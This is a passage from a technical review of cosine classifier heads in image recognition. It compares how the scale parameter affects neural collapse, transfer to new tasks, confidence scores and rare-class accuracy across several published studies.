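| Cosine, s = 30 | 77.66 | 63° | 1,913 | 70.33 | 81.68 |
| Cosine, s = 60 | 76.88 | 74° | 1,907 | 75.63 | 81.18 |

The 1,000 class vectors span at most 1,000 directions, and only the part of a feature inside that span affects the logits. A rank near 1,900 therefore means that the features carry a lot of variation that is useless for telling the ImageNet classes apart. At a scale of 5 the features were on average less than one degree from the span, and at 60 they were 35 degrees from it. Kobayashi's explanation for the transfer results is that this extra variation describes properties of objects that other tasks need. (Kobayashi's text gives the linear head's rank as 784 instead of 887, but either figure is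 below 1,000.)

Linear probes on six other datasets showed the same pattern. At a scale of 60, the cosine head beat the linear head on all seven datasets, by 2 points on textures to 15 on car models. At scales of 10 and 20 it did worse on all seven, even though 20 was the best fixed scale for ImageNet. Fine-tuning, which continues to train the whole network on the new task, reduced the advantage at 60 to between 0.6 and 2.3 points.

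A further experiment makes it more likely that the scale causes these differences. Kobayashi retrained the linear-head ResNet-50 with a cosine head. Its probe accuracy on CUB-200 fell from 69% to 51% at a scale of 10 and rose to 71.5% at a scale of 60, short of the 75.6% that training from scratch had produced. Retraining only the last of the network's four blocks gave nearly the same results.

Confidence scores are better at identifying unreliable predictions when the scale is small. Kobayashi tested how well a confidence score ranks correctly classified ImageNet images above misclassified ones, and above food photographs from outside the training classes. The measure was average precision, which is 1 for a perfect ranking.

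| Head | Misclassified images, largest logit | Food photographs, largest logit | Food photographs, feature length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.909 | 0.867 | 0.724 |
| Cosine, s = 10 | 0.940 | 0.901 | 0.838 |
| Cosine, s = 60 | 0.913 | 0.886 | 0.719 |

How well feature length identifies unfamiliar images therefore depends on the scale, which qualifies the argument that cosine-trained lengths are informative.

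Smaller scales also gave better results on two of three datasets with many rare classes. The three are ImageNet-LT and Places-LT, which are cut-down versions of larger collections, and iNaturalist 2018, which contains photographs of 8,142 species.

| Dataset | Linear | Estimated scale | s = 10 | s = 20 | s = 30 | s = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-LT | 48.51 | 49.16 | 49.00 | 49.06 | 48.14 | 45.61 |
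| iNaturalist 2018 | 66.76 | 67.75 | 57.36 | 67.21 | 67.87 | 64.94 |
| Places-LT | 27.19 | 28.00 | 27.19 | 25.86 | 24.80 | 23.72 |

Kobayashi reasons that a small scale keeps every class compact, which counteracts the tendency of common and rare classes to spread by different amounts. On iNaturalist, a scale of 10 was too small for so many classes, and the estimated scale of 18.5 avoided the resulting loss of accuracy. The estimated scale beat the linear head by 0.7 to 1.0 points on all three datasets, but these gains are in overall accuracy, which does not separate rare classes from common ones.

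Face recognition was much less sensitive to the scale. With the CosFace margin and 93,431 people, accuracy on LFW stayed between 99.70% and 99.80% at every scale from 10 to 60. On the harder AgeDB-30 test, accuracy was 97.0% at a scale of 10 and between 97.8% and 98.3% at larger scales.

### How long the ideal arrangement takes

Li and colleagues studied the same number from the side of training time. They compared cross-entropy with binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. Each logit has to fall on the correct side of a threshold, the class's bias b_k, and the loss for an image of class y is

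ln(1 + exp(b_y − s cos θ_y)) + Σ_{k≠y} ln(1 + exp(s cos θ_k − b_k))

In the unconstrained features model with balanced classes, they proved that this loss, like cross-entropy, is lowest at neural collapse whatever the scale. Its minimum is

ln(1 + e^(b−s)) + (K−1) ln(1 + e^(−b−s/(K−1)))

where b is now a single value shared by all classes. Cross-entropy leaves this shared value free, but binary cross-entropy fixes it. With ten classes and a scale of 8, the ideal logits are 8 for the correct class and −0.89 for the others, and the threshold settles between them at 4.67. For the threshold to fall between the two at all, the scale must exceed (1 − 1/K) ln(2K − 3), which is about 2.5 for ten classes and 7.6 for a thousand.

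Since the ideal arrangement is the same at every scale, what differs is how quickly training approaches it. Li and colleagues proved two results for each loss:

- As the scale shrinks towards zero, convergence slows in proportion to it.
- As the scale grows, the steps shrink exponentially once the images meet a condition. For cross-entropy, every training image must already be classified correctly. For binary cross-entropy, every image must also have a positive cosine with its own class vector and negative cosines with all the others.

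The condition for binary cross-entropy is stricter, so it keeps improving the angles after cross-entropy has nearly stopped. The proofs give an upper bound on the size of a single step, for given angles and a fixed learning rate. They do not by themselves establish how many steps training needs, so Li and colleagues measured that.

They trained a ResNet-18 on MNIST until every training image's cosines were within a small tolerance of the ideal values.

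| Scale | Epochs, cross-entropy | Epochs, binary cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28 | 24 |
| 4 | 64 | 22 |
| 5 | 31 | 14 |
| 6 | 77 | 15 |
| 8 | 435 | 37 |
| 9 | 1,448 | 53 |
| 9.5 | 2,083 | not run |
| 10 | more than 4,000 | 83 |
| 16 | not run | 2,076 |

The number of training epochs drops at a scale of 5 because the stopping tolerance was 0.001 below that point and 0.0035 from there on. The stopping rule does not explain the growth after that, but the simplified reasoning about pull predicts its size. At the ideal arrangement, the pull on the cosine is about 30 times weaker at a scale of 9.5 than at 6, and training took 27 times as many epochs. In fitted curves, each extra unit of scale multiplies the number of epochs by about 2.4 with cross-entropy and by 1.7 with binary cross-entropy.

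### Compact features and test accuracy

Li and colleagues then trained 56 ResNet-18s and 56 vision transformers on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, with one of each for every combination of 14 scales, two losses and two optimisers. They computed a compactness score (maximum 1) from the average cosine between images of the same class, and a separability score (maximum 0.556 for ten classes) from the average cosine between images of different classes. The table gives results for ResNet-18 with plain gradient descent. The first three result columns describe the training images under cross-entropy.

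| Scale | Cosine with own class vector | Compactness | Separability | Test accuracy, cross-entropy (%) | Test accuracy, binary cross-entropy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.995 | 0.554 | 44.18 | 44.12 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.999 | 0.555 | 78.95 | 76.76 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.998 | 0.555 | 80.69 | 82.34 |
| 8 | 0.94 | 0.960 | 0.535 | 79.76 | 81.83 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.862 | 0.394 | 78.91 | 82.14 |
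| 32 | 0.55 | 0.789 | 0.288 | 77.84 | 81.69 |
| 64 | 0.38 | 0.766 | 0.221 | 77.46 | 82.54 |

Li and colleagues conclude that, under a fixed training schedule, accuracy rises steadily with the scale while feature quality first rises and then falls. Their training accuracy fits this, reaching 100% at a scale of 3 and staying there, but their test accuracy does not. With cross-entropy, test accuracy peaks at a scale of 4 and then falls by 3.2 points, and with binary cross-entropy it levels off at about 82%. In these runs, which used neither weight decay nor data augmentation, the loosely arranged features at large scales coincided with slightly worse classification of new images.

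They also say that features at very small scales are better than the poor accuracy suggests, but this claim depends on how they measured separability. The score reaches its maximum whenever the classes are tight and their average directions cancel out. Ten classes placed at two opposite points, five at each, would get the maximum score of 0.556, although no classifier could tell apart the five classes at each point. Whole classes seem to have merged in a similar way with the optimiser AdamW, since training accuracy ended at exactly 70.00% for a scale of 0.5 and 90.00% for a scale of 1.

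At a scale of 64, the two scores imply an average cosine of 0.53 within classes and 0.56 between them. This is impossible under the published definitions, so the scores probably come from slightly different calculations. The cosine with the class vector is a safer measure, and it falls steadily as the scale grows. It fell less with AdamW, to 0.95 at a scale of 16 and 0.64 at 64, so part of the damage from a large scale comes from plain gradient descent taking tiny steps when gradients are tiny.

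Li and colleagues tested rare and unknown classes only at a scale of 32, so these results compare the two losses but give little evidence about the scale. On versions of CIFAR-100 in which the most common class has 100 times as many images as the rarest, binary cross-entropy reached 52.15% and cross-entropy 49.47%. With ten times as many, the figures were 69.49% and 69.30%. In four open-set tests, networks trained on a few classes had to recognise images of other classes as unknown. Binary cross-entropy had the higher AUROC in all four, by 0.6 to 2.4 points. Without biases, though, its AUROC on photographs of house numbers fell from about 95% to 67%, so this loss is poorly suited to heads that drop their biases, as most cosine heads do.

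Kobayashi and Li et al. agree that large scales leave features loosely grouped. Li et al. consider such features worse and expect them to do poorly on tasks that compare features. In Kobayashi's probes, however, the loosest features transferred best. Li et al. did not test transfer at different scales, so Kobayashi's evidence on transfer is stronger.

### Linear heads have a scale too

All this could count against cosine heads as much as for them, because a linear head whose feature and class vectors stay bounded in length also has a scale. Nobody sets that scale directly, but the lengths multiply the cosines just as s does. Pan and Cao (2023) made this precise for heads without biases in *Towards Understanding Neural Collapse*. If features have a typical length of at most α and class vectors have a length of at most β, the lowest possible loss is given by the cosine head's formula with αβ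 in place of s. Their guarantee that a nearly minimal loss implies nearly collapsed features also weakens exponentially as αβ grows, much like the convergence that Li and colleagues describe.

Weight decay usually keeps these lengths bounded. *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (Zhu, Ding and colleagues, 2021) proves that neural collapse is the only minimum of cross-entropy with weight decay, even without normalisation. *Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse* (2024) extends this kind of result from features treated as free variables to whole networks that have a wide first layer and end in at least two linear layers. Li and colleagues conjecture that weak weight decay acts like a large scale and strong weight decay like a small one, but they did not test this.

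Experiments with ordinary linear heads show the same trade-off that Kobayashi found with cosines. Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (*Unpacking Softmax*, 2025) trained networks at a high temperature, which corresponds to a small scale because it makes the initial logits small. All images then have nearly the same loss, and the network can reduce it only by making its logits larger. It does this by strengthening a few directions shared by successive layers, while the other directions grow more slowly.

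Training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet at a high temperature reduced the rank of the logits from 947 to 128. On data from another source, the accuracy of probes on the last layer was 5% below that of the best layer in the ordinary network, and 22% below it in the high-temperature one. Detection of unfamiliar images improved, with AUROC rising from 63.7% to 77.0% for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 and tested against CIFAR-10. Similar effects can arise without changing the temperature, because starting weights, layer widths and normalisation layers also affect the size of the logits. VGG-19, an older network with small initial logits, had collapsed features even at the ordinary temperature.

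Kobayashi's results suggest that the linear head has a hidden scale of roughly 30. On all seven transfer datasets, its probe accuracy fell between those of the cosine heads at scales of 20 and 40, and its features were about as far from their class vectors as those of the cosine head at 30. The cosine head's advantage at a scale of 60 may therefore come from its higher scale. Kobayashi tried many scales for the cosine head but only one setting of the linear head, and Masarczyk and colleagues raised the temperature, which lowers the hidden scale. Neither tested whether a linear head trained at a lower temperature would transfer as well as the best cosine head.

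Normalisation still adds control over the scale, which otherwise depends on weight decay, width and starting weights. It sets the scale to one number that stays fixed throughout training and is the same for every image and class. The rank results also suggest a difference that the scale alone does not explain. The linear head's features varied in fewer than 1,000 directions and lay within 8 degrees of the span of the class vectors, while cosine features at a similar angle to their own class vector varied in about 1,900 directions and lay 31 degrees from that span.

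### Predictions that evidence can test

The three views imply different results for transfer. If tight, evenly spaced classes make good general features, small scales and strong norm constraints should help on new tasks. If Kobayashi is right, they should hurt transfer, and a linear head should perform about as well as a cosine head once both have a similar effective scale.

Kobayashi's results suggest that rare classes do best with a scale just large enough for the number of classes. Researchers who favour removing magnitude expect most of the benefit to come from making the class vectors equal in length, which every cosine head does at any scale. Measuring accuracy on only the rare classes at several scales would distinguish between the two explanations.

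The timing of delayed generalisation can help test whether the scale matters more than growth in feature length. If test accuracy rises late because features are still slowly turning towards a better arrangement, a very large scale should lengthen the delay even when feature lengths are fixed, and a moderate scale should shorten it. If growing lengths cause the delay, fixing them should remove most of it at any reasonable scale.

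## Accuracy on the training classes and transfer to new tasks

The most direct evidence on transfer is conflicting. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, found that a cosine head beat a linear head on ImageNet but produced features that did much worse on other tasks. Koromilas and colleagues also found that a cosine head did better on ImageNet, but its features did slightly better on other tasks too.

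### Nine losses and a measure of separation

Kornblith and colleagues trained eight ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with each of nine losses. They used the ordinary softmax loss, a cosine head with a bias for each class, binary cross-entropy, squared error, and two losses that limit the logits, one by penalising the length of the logit vector and the other by dividing by that length. The other three losses were softmax with a common regulariser. Label smoothing moves a little of the target probability from the correct class to the others, dropout sets random feature entries to zero during training, and extra weight decay shrinks the last layer's weights more strongly.

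To measure how tightly each network grouped its classes, they used the cosine distance between two features, which is 1 minus their cosine:

R² = 1 − d_within / d_total

Here d_within is the average distance between two images of the same class, and d_total is the average distance between any two images. If the average cosine is 0.6 within classes and 0.2 across all images, the distances are 0.4 and 0.8, so R² is 0.5. With balanced classes, R² is also the share of the normalised features' variance that lies between classes. It equals 1 at neural collapse, but also when several classes collapse to the same point, so it is a poor measure of how the classes are spaced. Kornblith and colleagues therefore measured how much the cosines between class averages varied. The standard deviation of these cosines was 0.119 for ordinary softmax, 0.045 for the cosine head and 0.011 for squared error, so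 the networks with greater class separation also spaced their classes more evenly.

| Loss | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Class separation (R²) | Car models, linear probe (%) | Pet breeds, linear probe (%) | Mean of eight tasks, fine-tuned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 77.0 | 0.349 | 60.3 | 92.0 | 86.2 |
| Label smoothing | 77.6 | 0.420 | 54.8 | 92.9 | 86.3 |
| Binary cross-entropy | 77.9 | 0.427 | 56.1 | 92.5 | 86.3 |
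| Dropout | 77.5 | 0.461 | 54.7 | 92.6 | 86.4 |
| Logit normalisation | 77.8 | 0.517 | 45.4 | 92.0 | 85.2 |
| Extra weight decay | 77.7 | 0.572 | 50.3 | 92.4 | 86.4 |
| Logit penalty | 77.7 | 0.601 | 48.3 | 92.3 | 86.2 |
| Cosine head | 77.9 | 0.641 | 36.7 | 91.1 | 85.1 |
| Squared error | 77.2 | 0.845 | 15.3 | 84.7 | 85.6 |

Every alternative except squared error beat ordinary softmax on ImageNet by a statistically significant margin, and all of them, including squared error, separated the classes more. Their features were worse for most other tasks. Averaged over eight tasks, linear probes reached 76% accuracy on the ordinary softmax features, about 66% on the cosine head's features and about 48% on the squared-error features. The rank correlation between class separation and mean probe accuracy was −0.93. The same pattern appeared with nearest-neighbour classifiers and with a different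 network, Inception v3.

These effects are not specific to fixing the vectors' lengths. Label smoothing and binary cross-entropy, which do not constrain the lengths, also made each class cluster more tightly and lowered the accuracy of most probes.

### Features that fit the training classes too well

Kornblith and colleagues describe separated features as overfitted to the training classes rather than to the training images. They discarded each network's ImageNet head and trained a new one on 40,000 ImageNet images that the network had not seen. Ordinary softmax features did worst and the more separated features did substantially better, so separation helps when the new task has the same classes as the old one.

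The pet dataset fits this explanation. Of its 37 breeds, 25 are also ImageNet classes, and it is the only one of the eight tasks on which slightly more separation helped. Mapping an ImageNet classifier's predictions directly to breeds, without a probe, gave 71.2% accuracy. On chest X-rays, which look very different from ImageNet photographs, features from an ordinary softmax head did better than features from the cosine head on all five conditions tested.

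Kornblith and colleagues found that the choice of loss had little effect on how the network represented images until about its last third. In the penultimate layer, 92.8% of the entries were non-zero with ordinary softmax and fewer than 25% with the cosine head. Fine-tuning changes the late layers, which probably explains why fine-tuned accuracy hardly depended on the loss. The cosine head averaged 1.1 points below ordinary softmax, mostly because of one dataset of scenes, where it reached 56.9% and softmax reached 63.4%.

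### Sweeping the temperature

Kornblith and colleagues tested whether separation itself was responsible by changing only the temperature of the cosine head. The last column shows their linear-probe results averaged over the eight tasks.

| Temperature | Scale | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Class separation (R²) | Mean linear probe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 74.9 | 0.236 | 76.0 |
| 0.02 | 50 | 77.0 | 0.358 | 74.9 |
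| 0.03 | 33 | 77.5 | 0.475 | 72.5 |
| 0.04 | 25 | 77.6 | 0.562 | 69.7 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 77.6 | 0.634 | 67.0 |
| 0.06 | 17 | 77.5 | 0.693 | 64.2 |
| 0.07 | 14 | 77.5 | 0.738 | 61.6 |
| 0.08 | 12.5 | 77.6 | 0.770 | 58.9 |

When the scale was lowered from 25 to 12.5, ImageNet accuracy did not change, but mean probe accuracy fell by almost 11 points. ImageNet accuracy alone therefore gives no reason to prefer one of these networks to another.

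At a scale of 50, the cosine head gave nearly the same results as the linear head. Both reached 77.0% on ImageNet, and the cosine and linear heads had separations of 0.358 and 0.349 and mean probe accuracies of 74.9% and 76.0%, respectively. The linear head in these experiments therefore seems to have had an implicit scale of about 50, and most of the apparent damage from normalisation came from using a scale of about 20 instead.

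This agrees with Kobayashi, who found that larger scales gave better transfer. Kobayashi also repeated the sweep on three other networks. The table averages linear-probe results over seven tasks.

| Network | Linear head (%) | Cosine, s = 10 (%) | Cosine, s = 60 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-161 | 69.5 | 34.7 | 72.8 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 64.6 | 39.6 | 71.2 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 64.1 | 38.3 | 66.0 |

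The two sweeps differ on whether a cosine head can outperform a linear one. In Kobayashi's tests, it began to do so on most tasks at a scale between 30 and 50. In Kornblith and colleagues' tests, it at best matched the linear head, at a scale of 100 and with a loss of 2.1 points on ImageNet. A difference between the linear heads could explain this, because a linear head with a larger hidden scale is harder to outperform.

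### Comparing each class vector with the whole batch

Koromilas and colleagues treat length as the problem and neural collapse as the right target. They argue that an ordinary cosine head, which they call NormFace, reaches that target slowly because it compares each image with only K class vectors and because its loss ties the pull towards the right class to the push away from the wrong ones. They propose two replacements.

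Let θ_jy be the angle between the feature of image j and the vector of class y. For an image i of class y, the three losses are

- NormFace: −ln[ exp(s cos θ_iy) / Σ_c exp(s cos θ_ic) ], where the sum runs over all K classes
- NTCE: −ln[ exp(s cos θ_iy) / Σ_j exp(s cos θ_jy) ], where the sum runs over all M images in the batch
- NONL: the same as NTCE, except that the sum runs only over images from other classes

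NTCE (normalised temperature-scaled cross-entropy) compares the images in a batch for a given class, whereas NormFace compares the classes for a given image. With ten classes and a batch of 512, each comparison has 511 competitors instead of nine. Contrastive learning generally benefits from more competitors, because a small sample gives a poor estimate of the loss over the whole dataset.

The drawback is that some of those competitors belong to the same class, so the loss makes a class's images equally close to the class vector before it makes them all close. For example, if two images of a class have cosines of 0.9 and 0.5 with its vector, the scale is 10, and every other image is too far away to matter, the gradient of their summed NTCE losses pulls the second image towards the class vector with a strength of 9.6 and pushes the first away with the same strength.

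NONL (negatives-only normalisation loss) removes the conflict by leaving classmates out of the sum. In the same example, both images get a pull of 10 towards the class vector. This pull does not depend on how well the network classifies them, so it does not fade at a large scale as the ordinary cosine loss does. The effect of the scale on NONL may therefore differ from what Kobayashi and Kornblith et al. found for ordinary cosine heads.

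In the unconstrained features model with balanced classes, Koromilas and colleagues prove that NTCE and NONL, like NormFace, are lowest only at neural collapse.

### The classifier inside supervised contrastive learning

The head made of class averages, described earlier, rests on a proof by Koromilas and colleagues that supervised contrastive learning has the same minimisers as a loss with class vectors. Take a batch with n images of each class, let a be an image's normalised feature, and let μ_c be the average of the normalised features of class c. For an image of class y, their prototype loss simplifies to

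ln( (n−1) + n Σ_{c≠y} exp(−s(a·μ_y − a·μ_c)) )

This is a softmax-style loss whose class vectors are the class averages. It is a convex function of the gaps between the right class's score and the scores of the other classes, so the three-step derivation given earlier for the cosine head applies here too. The loss is therefore minimized only at neural collapse. Earlier work had already proved that the supervised contrastive loss is minimized at the same arrangement.

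(The published proof takes a different route, through a third expression meant to lie below both losses. That expression contains the logarithm of a difference that turns negative when classmates are spread out, so the proof has a gap, although the theorem holds.)

Koromilas and colleagues conclude that the class averages are the right classifier throughout training, before collapse as well as after it, but the theorem does not establish this. Two losses can share a minimum and behave very differently everywhere else, and the paper's contrastive networks stopped well short of collapse.

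The experiments provide better support. A head made of class averages matched a linear probe on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and reached 86.8% accuracy against the probe's 84.8% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. However, the two classifiers used different layers. Contrastive training adds a projection head, a small extra network between the features and the loss, which users normally discard after training. The class averages were computed from its 128-entry output, while the linear probe used the 2,048-entry features below it. Without a projection head, the class averages reached 70.1% on ImageNet instead of 75.1%, so the result depends on having one.

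### How close the networks came to collapse

Koromilas and colleagues compared their losses with a linear head and with a fixed equiangular head, which keeps the class vectors equally spread. The accuracies below are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The collapse measures come from the CIFAR-100 training images.

| Head or loss | CIFAR-100 accuracy (%) | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Squared distance to class vector | Effective rank within classes | Effective rank between classes |
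|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 72.1 | 75.4 | 0.83 | 96.4 | 57.1 |
| Fixed equiangular | 72.1 | 75.4 | 0.59 | 18.4 | 94.8 |
| NormFace | 72.4 | 76.4 | 0.01 | 13.6 | 96.2 |
| NTCE | 72.9 | 76.7 | 0.01 | 12.6 | 99.0 |
| NONL | 73.6 | 76.5 | 0.01 | 11.4 | 99.0 |
| Value at collapse | | | 0 | 0 | 99 |

Effective rank estimates how many directions a set of vectors spreads over. It equals exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i), where p_i is the i-th singular value of the matrix of vectors divided by the sum of all its singular values. Each singular value measures the matrix's extent in one independent direction. Three equal singular values give an effective rank of 3, while values of 1, 0.1 and 0.1 give about 1.8, although the ordinary rank is 3 in both cases. For 100 collapsed classes, the effective rank of the class averages is 99 because they spread evenly over 99 directions.

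Effective rank is less useful within classes because it depends only on the shares, so moving every feature ten times closer to its class average leaves it unchanged. The distance to the class vector is a better test of tightness. If Koromilas and colleagues normalised the vectors first, as the values suggest, the linear head's distance of 0.83 corresponds to an angle of about 54 degrees, and the normalised losses' 0.01 to about 6 degrees. By that measure, the normalised losses came very close to collapse on training images and the linear head did not. However, the linear head was closer to collapse in the relative difference in entropy between the class vectors and the class averages, which is 0 at collapse. This was 0.13 for the linear head and 0.30 for the three normalised losses.

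They also measured how quickly collapse happened on CIFAR-100. On four of five measures, the normalised losses reached the linear head's final value within 7.5% of its training iterations. Getting within 5% of full collapse took much longer, up to 79% of training for the distance between examples of the same class.

The accuracy gains are modest. Over five runs on CIFAR-100, NONL averaged 73.4% and the linear head 72.2%, with standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.3 points, so the difference is larger than the variation between runs. On CIFAR, each normalised loss used the best of 11 temperatures, while the linear head had one weight decay. The ImageNet figures are single runs at the best of three batch sizes. NONL needed batches of 8,192 images to reach 76.5%, and with batches of 2,048, about two images per class, it reached only 75.0%, below the linear head. On the 100-class subset, NONL improved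 accuracy by 0.5 points with ResNet-50, 0.2 with ResNet-101 and 0.3 with ResNet-152.

### Transfer and corrupted images

Koromilas and colleagues then tested transfer to eight other datasets. They also tested ImageNet networks on ImageNet-C, which damages the photographs in 15 ways, using noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortions. The benchmark's mean corruption error compares a network's errors with those of an older reference network, and lower is better.

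| Head or loss | Mean transfer over eight tasks (%) | Car models (%) | Mean corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 67.0 | 25.9 | 80.1 |
| Fixed equiangular | 54.6 | 9.8 | 79.2 |
| NormFace | 68.7 | 29.7 | 77.8 |
| NTCE | 68.3 | 28.1 | 77.6 |
| NONL | 70.7 | 38.1 | 77.8 |

NONL beat the linear head on all eight datasets except textures. Its average lead was 3.7 points, but about two fifths of the total gain came from the car models dataset, and without it the average lead falls to 2.5 points.

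The corruption results agree with those of Kornblith and colleagues, whose cosine head lowered the same error from 75.9 to 72.5. ImageNet-C uses the training classes, so tighter classes ought to help there. In Koromilas and colleagues' tests, NormFace cut the error on clean images by about 6% and the corruption error by only 3%, so the improvement on corrupted images may just reflect a more accurate classifier.

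The fixed equiangular head fits least well with a simple link between collapse and transfer. It was closer to collapse than the linear head on every measure in the earlier table and equally accurate on ImageNet, yet its transfer accuracy was 12 points lower. Koromilas and colleagues nonetheless conclude that geometry closer to collapse produces features that generalise better beyond the training data. Transfer accuracy did not rise steadily with collapse across their five methods. The least collapsed had a mean transfer accuracy of 67.0%, the next 54.6%, and the three most collapsed 68.3% to 70.7%. They also measured collapse only on CIFAR, so if the transferred networks were trained on ImageNet, as seems likely, their degree of collapse is unknown.

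### Why the studies disagree

The difference in scale makes the disagreement harder to explain. Kornblith and colleagues' best cosine head for ImageNet had a scale of about 20. Koromilas and colleagues give the temperature of their ImageNet classifiers as 0.1 in one place and 0.2 in another, which means a scale of 10 or 5. Going by both sweeps described above, classifiers with such a small scale should transfer poorly.

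A projection head does not explain it either. Features taken from below one could have escaped most of the collapse, but Koromilas and colleagues describe a projection head only for supervised contrastive learning. Their cosine classifiers normalise the network's features directly, as do those of Kobayashi and of Kornblith and colleagues.

The probes are a more promising explanation. Kornblith and colleagues fitted theirs with L-BFGS, an optimiser that can solve such problems almost exactly, and chose the strength of the weight penalty for each dataset from 45 values. Kobayashi also used L-BFGS. Koromilas and colleagues report neither the training set nor the probe settings alongside their transfer results, but the absolute numbers suggest that something differed.

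| Study | Head | Car models (%) | Food (%) | Flowers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kornblith and colleagues | Linear | 60.3 | 74.6 | 94.0 |
| Kornblith and colleagues | Cosine, s = 12.5 | 25.7 | 53.7 | 63.2 |
| Kobayashi | Linear | 46.4 | 67.1 | 86.4 |
| Kobayashi | Cosine, s = 10 | 23.4 | 48.2 | 55.5 |
| Koromilas and colleagues | Linear | 25.9 | 68.0 | 81.4 |
| Koromilas and colleagues | Cosine, s = 5 or 10 | 29.7 | 69.8 | 83.2 |

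On car models, the cosine heads in all three studies score between 23% and 30%, but the linear heads' scores differ enormously, so the disagreement is over the linear baseline. On food and flowers, the linear heads score fairly close to one another, but Koromilas and colleagues' cosine head does far better than the other two.

Their linear head also reached only 67.0% on pet breeds, below the 71.2% that Kornblith and colleagues got by mapping ImageNet predictions to breeds without a probe. Either the network was trained on a smaller dataset than full ImageNet, or the probe was far from optimal.

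A weak probe could favour features with tight classes. With squared error, gradient descent fits high-variance feature directions much faster than low-variance ones. By the time it has fitted a direction of variance 1 almost perfectly, it may have fitted only 63% of a direction with variance 0.01. Fine details, such as the differences between two car models, probably lie in the low-variance directions. Stopping early would then miss much of the useful information in a linear head's features, and the comparison would depend on the high-variance directions, which a normalised head arranges well. This is a guess, but refitting the probes would be an easy way to test it.

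For now, Kornblith and colleagues' result deserves more weight for ordinary cosine heads at small scales. They averaged results over eight networks per loss, tuned the probes, and found the same pattern with a second network and a second kind of classifier. Kobayashi's sweep independently reproduced the dependence on scale in four networks. Neither study tested NONL, and its lead over NormFace under one shared protocol suggests that how a loss tightens the classes can matter as well as how much it tightens them.

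### When the new classes are finer than the old ones

Coarse-to-fine transfer tests whether a network trained on broad classes can tell apart their sub-classes. For example, CIFAR-10 has a single dog class, while ImageNet has 90 breeds that fall under it. If a network trained on CIFAR-10 collapsed completely, even on new images, every dog would have the same feature. A probe would then give every dog the same answer, so with equal numbers of each breed it would be right for at most 1 dog in 90.

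Real networks don't collapse completely on new images, so their features keep some of the detail. But Koromilas and colleagues propose losses whose target is full collapse, and they acknowledge that collapsed features may not separate sub-classes well. They regard this as outside the standard test, in which a network learns from a large dataset and transfers to smaller ones.

Several standard transfer tasks contain a good deal of coarse-to-fine transfer, so the boundary between the two is not so clear. ImageNet has one hummingbird class, while Birdsnap, one of Kornblith and colleagues' transfer datasets, has nine species of hummingbird. None of the 196 car models in the car dataset is an ImageNet class either. The cosine head lost 10 points on Birdsnap and 24 on cars, but less than 3 on CIFAR-10, whose classes are broader than ImageNet's.

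Yoo, Lee and colleagues, in *How Classifier Features Transfer to Downstream*, explain how sub-classes merge in a simple case: a two-layer network with random starting weights, trained for one gradient step on a squared-error loss. With two training classes, the step adds a component to the features that depends on a new input x only through β·x, where β is the average of the training inputs after reversing the sign of every input from the second class. The sign of β·x therefore shows which training class the new input falls under.

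If two new classes fall under different training classes, the learned component moves them further apart the more they resemble those training classes. If both fall under the same training class, a stronger resemblance makes each new class more compact but also makes the two harder to separate. An input orthogonal to β keeps only its random initial features. These effects occur without a norm constraint or collapse, so ordinary classification already starts to merge sub-classes, and collapse completes the merging.

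One way around this is to confine the collapse to the last layer and take the features from lower layers. Harun and colleagues (2025) enforced collapse at the classification layer, controlled it in the layers below and reported strong transfer. Koromilas and colleagues cite this as evidence that collapse at the last layer is compatible with good transfer. It is weaker support for using the collapsed layer's features on the new task, as a probe on a cosine classifier normally does.

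### An experiment to settle it

To settle the disagreement, one team would need to train one architecture, say ResNet-50, on ImageNet with every head in a single experiment. The heads would be the cosine head, NTCE and NONL at scales from 5 to 100, the fixed equiangular head, and linear heads with several strengths of weight decay, so that their hidden scale varies too. The team would train each network several times on the same schedule.

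Each set of frozen features would then get two probes, one solved almost exactly with a tuned penalty and one trained by gradient descent for a fixed number of epochs. If cosine heads at a scale of 10 beat linear heads only with the gradient-descent probe, the probing protocol explains Koromilas and colleagues' result. If they win with both probes, the sweeps by Kobayashi and by Kornblith and colleagues must have left out a relevant part of the training recipe.

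Collapse would need to be measured in the same networks, on both ImageNet training images and new images, using class separation and the angle to the class vector. Comparing networks with the same separation but different losses would show whether NONL's advantage comes only from how tightly it clusters each class. The transfer tasks should also be grouped by whether their classes are the same as ImageNet's, finer or unrelated. If collapse harms transfer by hiding sub-classes, accuracy should drop most on the tasks with finer classes.

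## Rare classes and few examples

Datasets collected outside the laboratory usually contain many images of some classes and few of others, and an ordinary linear head trained on them learns class vectors of unequal length. Each training image moves its own class vector along the feature h by an amount proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the head already gives that class. In ImageNet-LT, the most common class has 1,280 images and the rarest has 5, so one vector gets 256 times as many of these updates as the other, while weight decay shrinks both by the same fraction at every step. Kang, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition*, found that the trained vectors were longer for classes with more images. *Improving Long-Tailed Object Detection with Balanced Group Softmax and Metric Learning* (2025) still gives this imbalance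 as the reason object detectors favour common classes.

Suppose a linear head has no biases, and its weight vector has length 2 for a common class and length 1 for a rare class. An image's feature h has a cosine of 0.45 with the common class's vector and 0.8 with the rare class's vector. The logits are then 0.9|h| and 0.8|h|, so the head chooses the common class, although the feature is 63 degrees from the common class's vector and only 37 degrees from the rare class's.

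If the feature lies between the two class vectors in the same plane, the vectors are 100 degrees apart. If they had equal lengths, the boundary between the classes would be 50 degrees from each. With a length of 2 for the common class and 1 for the rare class, the boundary is 66 degrees from the common class's vector and 34 degrees from the rare one's.

### Rescaling the class vectors after training

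Kang and colleagues corrected the lengths without any further training by replacing each class vector with

w_k / |w_k|^a

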